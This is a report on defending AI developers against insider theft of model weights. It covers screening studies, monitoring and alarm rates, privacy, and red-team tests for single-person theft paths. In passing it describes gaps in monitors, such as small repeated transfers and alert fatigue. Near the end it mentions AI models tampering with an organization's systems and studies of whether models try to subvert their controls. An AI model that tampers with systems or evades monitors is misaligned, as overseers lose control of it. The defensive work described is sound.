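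If a result is worrying, the IAEA suggests that a nuclear plant might temporarily reduce the person's access until it can reassess them, and might offer help with financial, medical or psychological problems, so the result need not lead to dismissal. Reducing access is easier for an AI developer whose tools handle routine work, because an engineer who loses direct access for a month can still use those tools to run the clusters.

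### Evidence from known offenders

CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, found no demographic profile of a malicious insider. It did find that people who sabotage their employer's computer systems are typically system administrators, programmers or other technical staff with privileged access, and that they usually want revenge for something that happened at work.

In *Insider Threat Study* (2005), Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues examined 49 insider cases from 1996 to 2002 for CERT and the US Secret Service. Of the offenders, 86% held technical posts, and about 80% had already attracted attention for worrying or inappropriate behaviour, such as lateness, poor work or arguments with colleagues. In 31% of cases, someone else knew about the insider's plans or activities.

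A specific event or series of events, often a dismissal, a dispute or a demotion, triggered 92% of the attacks. Screening every six months could easily miss such an event. An engineer screened in January and demoted in February would not face another check until July, and an engineer can steal weights in far less time. Managers should therefore warn the security team before they demote or dismiss someone with privileged access, so that the team can review that person's permissions the same day.

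Departures need the most care. Former employees and contractors carried out 59% of the attacks, and in 26% of cases they succeeded because the employer had never disabled their access. Removing permissions promptly when people leave costs less than any psychological assessment and doesn't require predicting anyone's behavior.

Keeney and colleagues excluded cases in which the main motive was theft or financial gain. An angry saboteur may be easier to notice than a thief, who has good reason to stay on friendly terms with everyone. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) covers a more comparable group, 83 people who were convicted of, or pleaded guilty to, crimes involving the unauthorized removal of US Defense Department material. In 32 cases (39%), other people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest. RAND's figure of "almost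 40 percent" comes from this study.

In the cases Jaros and colleagues studied, money was the most common motive, but the financial behaviour that government vetting looks for was comparatively rare. Mishandling protected information was among the more common warning signs, so an AI developer might learn more from an engineer's repeated attempts to get round data-handling rules than from a credit report. However, the study relied on public sources, which may record security breaches more fully than private debts.

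### What these samples cannot show

Both studies report how many offenders behaved oddly beforehand, but neither counted honest colleagues who were also late or argumentative, so we can't tell from them how many people who behave oddly go on to steal.

Suppose a developer has 150 platform engineers, and each year 10% of them worry a colleague enough to be reported. That makes 15 reports a year about honest people. If there is one attempted theft every ten years, and colleagues notice and report something in 39% of those cases, they will report a real thief about once every 26 years. In that time, the security team will also receive nearly 400 reports about honest engineers.

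The 39% could also be too high or too low. Odd behaviour may have helped the authorities catch these offenders, in which case thieves who behaved normally are underrepresented. Colleagues may also reinterpret ordinary incidents as warnings after an arrest. On the other hand, the public record may omit things that colleagues noticed.

The 86% figure also doesn't mean that technical staff are more likely than others to be dishonest. People with access to a computer system can sabotage it more easily, and the figure alone doesn't show what share of all employees had that access.

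Psychological testing has a similar problem. *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019) examined whether the Defense Department could prevent insider attacks by testing every applicant. According to PERSEREC, the department's personnel security research centre, the literature and the experts interviewed for the study suggested that personality traits and mental health symptoms are relevant to the risk. But many more honest people than thieves will have any such trait or symptom, so a company that rejected everyone with it would turn away mostly honest applicants.

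RAND is still right that employees should be trained to report concerns. Most reports will be about someone who is tired, unhappy or struggling, so managers should first ask whether the person needs help.

### Recording and reviewing privileged work

A developer can record the commands an engineer types during a privileged session, along with their output. Reviewers can then see an unusual action in context. They can't watch everything, so RAND recommends checking a sample of sensitive interactions by hand.

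Software can check every session against a baseline of normal activity. RAND's third security level calls for alerts on signs such as a large increase in data volume or an unusually long connection. The fourth level requires every communication with the protected systems to match one of a small set of well-understood uses, and anything else raises an alert. Once staff understand the cause of an alert, they either add the communication to the permitted uses or respond to it as a breach.

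Monitoring depends on logs that the monitored engineers can't edit. RAND suggests sending the logs to a separate network through a data diode, a hardware device that lets data pass in only one direction, so that an engineer on the monitored system has no connection through which to alter them. The IAEA advises reviewing refused access requests as well as approved ones.

It is particularly hard to define normal activity for platform engineers. If someone in finance moved 2 TB at three in the morning, the security team should call them at once, but a storage engineer might do the same to repair a fault. Keeney and colleagues found that 58% of attacks took place outside normal working hours, when on-call engineers also deal with many outages.

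An engineer's past activity is a poor guide to what is normal for them. Someone who has been fixing small faults may start work on opening a data centre and move more data in a week than in the previous six months. Comparing teammates doesn't help much if each has a different project. AI agents that run overnight under an engineer's credentials make the timing of activity even less informative.

Comparing each action with its authorization is more useful than comparing it with the engineer's habits. A copy to an approved destination during approved hours is normal even at three in the morning, and a copy that nobody approved is abnormal at any hour. The IAEA similarly notes that written operating procedures give colleagues a baseline for noticing and challenging departures. Approval records also let a developer check its copies against outgoing data.

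### How many alarms would be real

Even a fairly accurate monitor will mostly flag honest people, because attempts at theft are so rare. Suppose it watches 150 engineers and wrongly flags each of them in 1% of months. That produces 150 × 12 × 0.01 = 18 false alarms a year. If one engineer attempts a theft every ten years and the monitor detects 80% of attempts, it produces an average of 0.08 real alarms a year:

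share of alarms that are real = 0.08 ÷ (18 + 0.08) = about 1 in 226

A monitor that caught every attempt would improve this only to 1 in 181. Reducing false alarms helps much more, and narrowing engineers' jobs makes that possible. For instance, if engineers copy checkpoints only through an approved tool, the monitor can ignore the tool's routine transfers and flag any attempt to open the files directly. RAND likewise notes that giving people with sensitive access simpler, more restricted devices reduces the noise in monitoring.

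| Engineers monitored | Monthly false-alarm rate | Attempts at theft | False alarms a year | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 with broad jobs | 1% | One in 10 years | 18 | 1 in 226 |
| 150 with narrow jobs | 0.2% | One in 10 years | 3.6 | 1 in 46 |
| 30 with narrow jobs | 0.2% | One in 50 years | 0.7 | 1 in 46 |

The last row assumes that cutting the number of privileged engineers to a fifth also cuts attempts to a fifth. The share of alarms that are real then stays the same, but the security team gets fewer than one false alarm a year and can investigate each one thoroughly.

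Combining signals looks even more promising. The IAEA notes that signs that seem insignificant separately may indicate a malicious act when considered together. If two independent monitors each had the first row's error rates, and the developer acted only when both flagged the same engineer in the same month, about one alarm in four would be real. The detection rate would fall from 80% to 64%. But the monitors would seldom be independent, because a serious outage causes late hours, large transfers and emergency access at once.

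All these rates are assumptions, and nobody knows how often engineers try to steal weights. Eighteen alarms a year, or roughly one every three weeks, is manageable, but reviewers of alarms, like approvers of copies, may grow careless when nearly everything they see is harmless. A developer should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions, and should never discipline someone because of an alarm alone.

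### Privacy, fairness and morale

Some of the screening the IAEA describes, which can draw on financial records, medical records and social media, would be very intrusive at an ordinary company. The IAEA warns that national laws may restrict these checks. European Union data protection law also requires any monitoring by employers to be necessary and proportionate. A developer needs legal advice in every country where its engineers work, and may have to run different programmes in different offices.

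Model weights are very large files, so a developer can monitor their movement without reading anyone's private messages. Other secrets are harder to protect this way. In the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that some of the techniques used to build models can leak in a brief conversation. They expect that protecting these techniques from the most capable states could require intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Limits on copying would do more to protect the weights, so a developer shouldn't impose all of these measures on platform engineers for that purpose alone.

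Screening can also turn into suspicion of particular nationalities. Jaros and colleagues found no demographic profile of offenders. Of the 57 whose citizenship they could establish, 40 were born US citizens and 17 were naturalized. These numbers aren't enough to tell whether either group is riskier, because the study didn't compare the offenders with the department's whole workforce.

Some governments threaten the relatives of people living abroad, which is a reason to protect engineers who may face such threats. It is a poor argument for nationality checks that would exclude them. If 60 of the 150 engineers had close family overseas, a rule based on family would flag all 60 to find, at most, one attempted theft a decade. It would also miss an engineer with no foreign ties who wanted money. Everyone in the same role should face the same checks, and anyone under pressure should be able to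 report it without losing their job. The IAEA recommends encouraging staff to report intimidation, and RAND's fifth level includes physical protection for people who handle sensitive material.

Heavy monitoring could drive away good engineers, who can often find work elsewhere. It could also create the grievances it is meant to detect, since revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of the sabotage cases. At a false-alarm rate of 1% a month, an honest engineer has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in five years. At 0.2% a month, the chance falls to 11%, so narrower jobs are fairer to engineers as well as easier to monitor.

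After an alarm, a reviewer should check approvals and the on-call schedule before contacting the engineer, and keep harmless alarms out of personnel files. Jaros and colleagues recommend training the people who issue disciplinary notices in conflict resolution or de-escalation. The same training would suit investigators.

It is hard to monitor for theft without also flagging whistleblowers, because an engineer preparing to report a safety problem may open unfamiliar files and contact people outside the company, as a thief might. If managers can search the monitoring records to find out who spoke to a regulator, employees will keep quiet about safety problems and about colleagues who worry them.

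A whistleblower may need documents but almost never needs a copy of the weights. The developer can therefore confine monitoring to the systems that hold or protect the weights, and forbid managers from using the records for anything else. Searching the records for a named employee should require approval from someone outside that employee's management chain, just as copying the weights requires a second person. RAND's fourth security level also calls for clear instructions on reporting suspected illegitimate access, including to the FBI if a senior official is involved. Employees also need a protected way to report other safety problems, which those instructions don't cover.

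### What AI developers disclose

Anthropic's plan to search its logs for worrying behaviour by insiders is public, and OpenAI's job postings mention insider threats. Outsiders can't tell from these how often either company screens its engineers or how many of its alarms are false.

A criminal case in October 2026 revealed a little more about how OpenAI investigates its staff. Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, reports that OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September. OpenAI says it used its own models to understand the device and identify who had planted it. The authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, three days before a scheduled flight abroad. The engineer is presumed innocent. The news outlet Ifeng reported in November 2026 that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

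OpenAI says nobody took model weights, source code or customer data. The case is therefore evidence of how the company responds to a suspicious object, but not of whether its screening or monitoring could stop a platform engineer from copying a checkpoint.

A developer could disclose more without helping a thief. It could publish how many people its programme covers, how often it screens them, and how an engineer can challenge a result. It could also use a confidential annex, like the one Delaney and colleagues recommend for other details about insider threats, to give regulators the number of alarms and the share that proved harmless.

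## Testing whether one engineer could still take the weights

A developer's approvals, transfer limits and monitoring can each be sound and still leave gaps between them. To find these gaps, evaluators look for single-person paths, meaning any series of actions that one engineer could complete alone to get a usable copy of the weights outside the developer's control.

### Criteria before results

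The IAEA recommends comparing evaluation results with criteria fixed beforehand. At a nuclear plant, the state authority usually sets these criteria, based on the potential consequences of a malicious act and its likelihood of success. AI developers mostly have to write their own. Delaney and colleagues note that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a developer to describe its safeguards and follow its own plan, but set no minimum standard for the plan.

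Someone outside the platform and security teams should write and date the pass criteria before the first test. A team that sees a disappointing result before the criteria are set will be tempted to call it good enough.

The criteria should also cover acts that do little harm in themselves. The IAEA gives the example of an insider who changes the detection level of a radiation monitor. The consequences may be acceptable, but the plant may still need to prevent the act because it is so easy. An AI developer should fail the test if an engineer can raise the threshold for alerts on outgoing data without anyone's approval, even if no weights are taken.

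### From a job to a result

The IAEA suggests pairing each target with a defined insider. A developer's targets are the places that hold complete copies of the weights, and its inventory of jobs supplies the insiders. Eight jobs and six kinds of location make 48 pairs, which would take 16 working days at three a day. For each pair, the evaluator:

1. lists the job's powers, including emergency access and anything the person could grant themselves
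2. checks whether those powers are enough to get the files, decrypt them and send them past the boundary
3. records which controls would block the theft, expose it or identify the person
4. compares the result with the criteria
5. asks the system's owner to repair any failure, then repeats the evaluation

Three entries in the record might look like this:

| Job and copy | What blocks a theft | What exposes it | What identifies the person | Result |
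|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage engineer, main storage | Only approved machines can get the keys | Byte counts compared every five minutes | Personal account | Pass |
| Release engineer, inference servers | Nothing, because some servers accept unreviewed code | Byte counts compared weekly | Personal account | Fail |
| On-call cluster engineer, training cluster | Nothing, because emergency access includes the keys | An alert to the engineer's own team | Nothing, because the team shares an account | Fail |

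The second row fails even though the developer would know who took the weights. The IAEA distinguishes interrupting a malicious act, which means stopping it before it is complete, from neutralizing the insider. It considers a non-violent insider neutralized once the plant has identified them. That standard is too lenient for weights, because the copy may already be out of reach. A developer should pass a row only if a control blocks the theft or someone could interrupt it.

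The evaluator should consider what one engineer could do over several months. The IAEA notes that insiders can spread their actions over a long period and in no predictable order. They may also hide material on site until it is easier to remove. An unregistered copy of the weights on an internal server should therefore count as a failure even if it never leaves the company.

Under RAND's third security level, the whole system counts as failing if either of its two independent layers of defence fails, so reviewers have to test each layer separately. Suppose each layer stops 95% of attempts, so only one in 400 gets through both. If one layer fails completely, one in 20 gets through. A team that made 20 attempts against the whole system would have a 36% chance of seeing them all fail, and might then report that nothing was wrong. Testing the broken layer separately would reveal the problem on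 the first attempt.

### Collusion and slow theft

The 70 people in the earlier example could form 2,415 pairs or 54,740 groups of three, too many to examine one by one. The IAEA acknowledges this difficulty and suggests evaluating the measures that hinder collusion, such as compartmentalization and surveillance.

A developer can also check pairs of jobs instead of pairs of people. Eight jobs give only 36 pairs, including those where both people have the same job. For each pair, the evaluator can check whether the two people together have enough power to take the weights and, if so, whether the approval rules let them approve each other's requests.

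The IAEA recommends much the same method for protracted theft as for abrupt theft, but with allowance for the greater chance of noticing a repeated act. Repetition does raise the chance that random checks will catch a theft, but it doesn't help an alert with a fixed threshold, because a transfer too small to trigger the alert the first time will still be too small the hundredth time.

Evaluators therefore need to find out whether anyone adds up small discrepancies over time. Without moving any data, they can add a series of small, invented discrepancies to a copy of the records, give it to the usual reviewer, and see whether the reviewer notices.

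### What each kind of test can show

A permissions review is the cheapest test and the only one that can easily cover every employee. It shows what the settings allow but not whether the software enforces them. RAND's third level adds frequent comparisons between the security software in use and a protected reference copy, called a gold image. A mismatch may indicate a breach or only a mistake, but the developer has to correct it either way.

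In a discussion exercise, the people who run storage, keys, networks and security talk through an imagined incident. They might discuss who would get the alert if a terabyte of unexplained data were leaving on a Sunday night, and who could cut the connection. In an afternoon, they may discover that nobody on duty has the authority to cut it. But the exercise shows only what people believe would happen. The IAEA uses practical tests to get figures that discussion doesn't provide, such as the probability of detection.

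A company can get stronger evidence from a red team, a group it authorizes to attack its own systems. RAND's third security level calls for a highly capable outside team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and employee credentials to test insider threats. The team can request any further access that would let it test other parts of the system. At the fourth level, a team also starts from the server that holds the weights and looks for ways to get data out.

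To avoid putting the real weights at risk, the team can try to steal a decoy, a file of random numbers as large as the model and under the same controls, and copy it only to places that belong to the developer. A successful theft would show that a path exists, but the developer would learn less from a failure, because outsiders who have studied a system for a month may not know it as well as an engineer who has run it for five years. Adding one of the platform engineers to the team would reduce this gap.

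Automated tests can run continuously. RAND's fourth level calls for software inside the protected systems that keeps trying to copy itself and contact an address on the internet, which some practitioners call blue-dye testing. A simpler version tries to send out a harmless marked file and raises an alarm if the file arrives. If the boundary fails at a random time, an annual test will find the fault after six months on average, and a daily test after half a day. But the software can try only the routes its developers thought of. A small file also can't test the transfer rate limit, so some test files should be large.

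In an outage drill, engineers repair a simulated fault under realistic time pressure. Evaluators check that emergency access did not expose the keys, that the security team got an alert, and that the access expired. They can also measure how much the controls delayed the repair.

The IAEA warns that an insider on the response team might use an exercise, or create an emergency, to disguise a malicious act. The developer should therefore keep its monitoring and transfer limits on during exercises. The security team should treat every alert as real until it has matched the alert to the written plan for the exercise.

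### One developer before and after redesign

Suppose the developer with 70 people in its inventory runs this evaluation three times. Based on the inventory, 35 of them appeared able to take the weights alone. The first trials add six on-call engineers to that count, because their emergency access lets them deploy code without review.

The developer then redesigns the jobs and tests again. This time it finds two people who could still take the weights alone, because they administer the new approval system and can exempt an action from approval. It fixes this by requiring a second person for any change to the approval rules. It also builds tools for the two most common emergencies and tests a third time.

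| Measure | Criterion | Before | After redesign | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with a single-person path | 0 | 41 | 2 | 0 |
| Fewest people needed for a full copy | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Typical time to detection | 10 minutes | 4 days | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Emergency accesses a month | 10 | 38 | 14 | 8 |
| Hours of engineering delay added a month | 225 | 30 | 310 | 220 |

The criterion for delay is about 2% of the working time of 70 people. Without it, the security team could meet the other criteria by making the engineers' jobs unworkable.

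The redesign removed 95% of the single-person paths, but one person could still take a full copy. The redesign itself created the last two paths, so the developer has to repeat the whole evaluation after a repair.

All five measures can mislead. A count of zero means only that the evaluators found no single-person path. If a cloud provider hasn't said what its staff can do, the developer should report zero paths among its own employees and an unknown number at the provider.

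The minimum number of people needed to copy the full weights includes willing accomplices but not careless approvers, so the developer should also report how many test requests its approvers wrongly approved.

The time to detection leaves out thefts that nobody detects. If the security team noticed only six of the ten trials run before the redesign, typically after four days, the table would still show four days. The transfer limit determines whether six minutes is fast enough. At 1 MB a second, 360 MB would leave in that time, about 0.01% of a 3 TB model. Over an unrestricted 100-gigabit link, the whole model would be gone in four minutes. A better measure is therefore the amount of data that has left by the time someone can stop the transfer.

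Emergency accesses may fall because there are fewer outages. If the 38 accesses came in a month with 19 outages and the eight in a month with four, engineers used emergency access twice per outage in both months. The number can also fall because engineers have found an unofficial way to get access.

An average doesn't show who bears the delay. If ten on-call engineers account for all 220 hours, each loses 22 hours a month, or almost 14% of their working time, and has a strong reason to look for a way round the controls. A very short delay can also be a problem, because it may mean that approvers aren't reading requests.

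### How a test can give false comfort

Telling staff the date of a trial can easily spoil it, because approvers will read that day's requests unusually carefully. The developer should tell employees that trials happen but give the dates to only two or three people. One of them must be able to confirm that a trial is authorized before the security team calls the police.

A security team that organizes the tests may leave out its own administrators. In the example, the evaluators found the last two ways one person could take the weights only because they included the people who ran the approval system in the tests. The evaluators should therefore report to someone senior to both the platform and security teams, such as the chief executive or a board committee.

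A third mistake is to test only the people named on the permissions list. The developer in the example had 25 named readers, so it would have missed 16 of the 41 people who could take the weights without help.

Even a thorough result can go out of date within weeks. Suppose a reorganization merges the storage and key teams, whose members then share on-call duty. Every permission has a valid approval and all the software matches the gold image, but each on-call engineer can now get both the files and the keys. The IAEA recommends repeating evaluations periodically, particularly when the threat, the protective measures or the way people work changes. A developer could require a new evaluation before merging such teams or adding a cloud provider.

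### What outsiders can verify in late 2026

No audit, risk report or embedded assessment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to report whether engineers at a leading AI developer could take its weights. Developers may have tested this privately. Outsiders can read what a company promises, which insiders it excludes from those promises, and what its outside evaluators have agreed to examine, but they can't check how many ways one person could take the weights alone.

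Anthropic acknowledges in its risk reports that ASL-3 leaves out sophisticated insiders, but that acknowledgment isn't a test result. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes the two categories of risk in the August report: catastrophic harms, such as AI helping develop biological weapons, and smaller hazards, such as AI models tampering with an organization's systems. Neither description mentions theft by staff.

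Embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work within a company, could provide better evidence. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It is also working with other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, not staff access, but it shows what the public might learn from an embedded test of insider controls. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected important evidence.

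Evaluators with this kind of access can also disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside evaluator of insider controls would need the same freedom.

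OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four assessors that will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Neither Apollo Research's announcement nor Transluce's describes a test of what engineers could take. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

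These choices partly reflect researchers' recommendations. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessments cover at least three areas: monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. It also recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter. Staff access is not one of the three areas, but it overlaps with the second because agents often work with an engineer's credentials. Evaluators who find that an agent could reach the weights should check whether the engineer who started it could too.

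*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven risks of giving outsiders deep access, including theft of the model, stolen credentials and access that continues after the evaluation ends. The paper argues that developers restrict access because of such risks, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. A test of insider controls can avoid part of this problem by using decoy weights, so that testers never have to handle the real ones. The testers would still learn where the defences are weak, so the developer should screen them and limit their access as it does for its own engineers.

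Regulators may be able to see more than the public. According to Delaney and colleagues, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must protect against insider threats and describe their security measures to the European AI Office. A description doesn't show whether the measures work, and Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies also report security tests focused on insiders, including insiders who have help from a foreign intelligence service.

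A developer could safely publish a short statement, signed by the outside testers, that gives the date of the test, the number of jobs it covered, the criteria, and whether the developer met them. The developer could tell regulators how many failures it has yet to fix, and publish that number only after fixing them.
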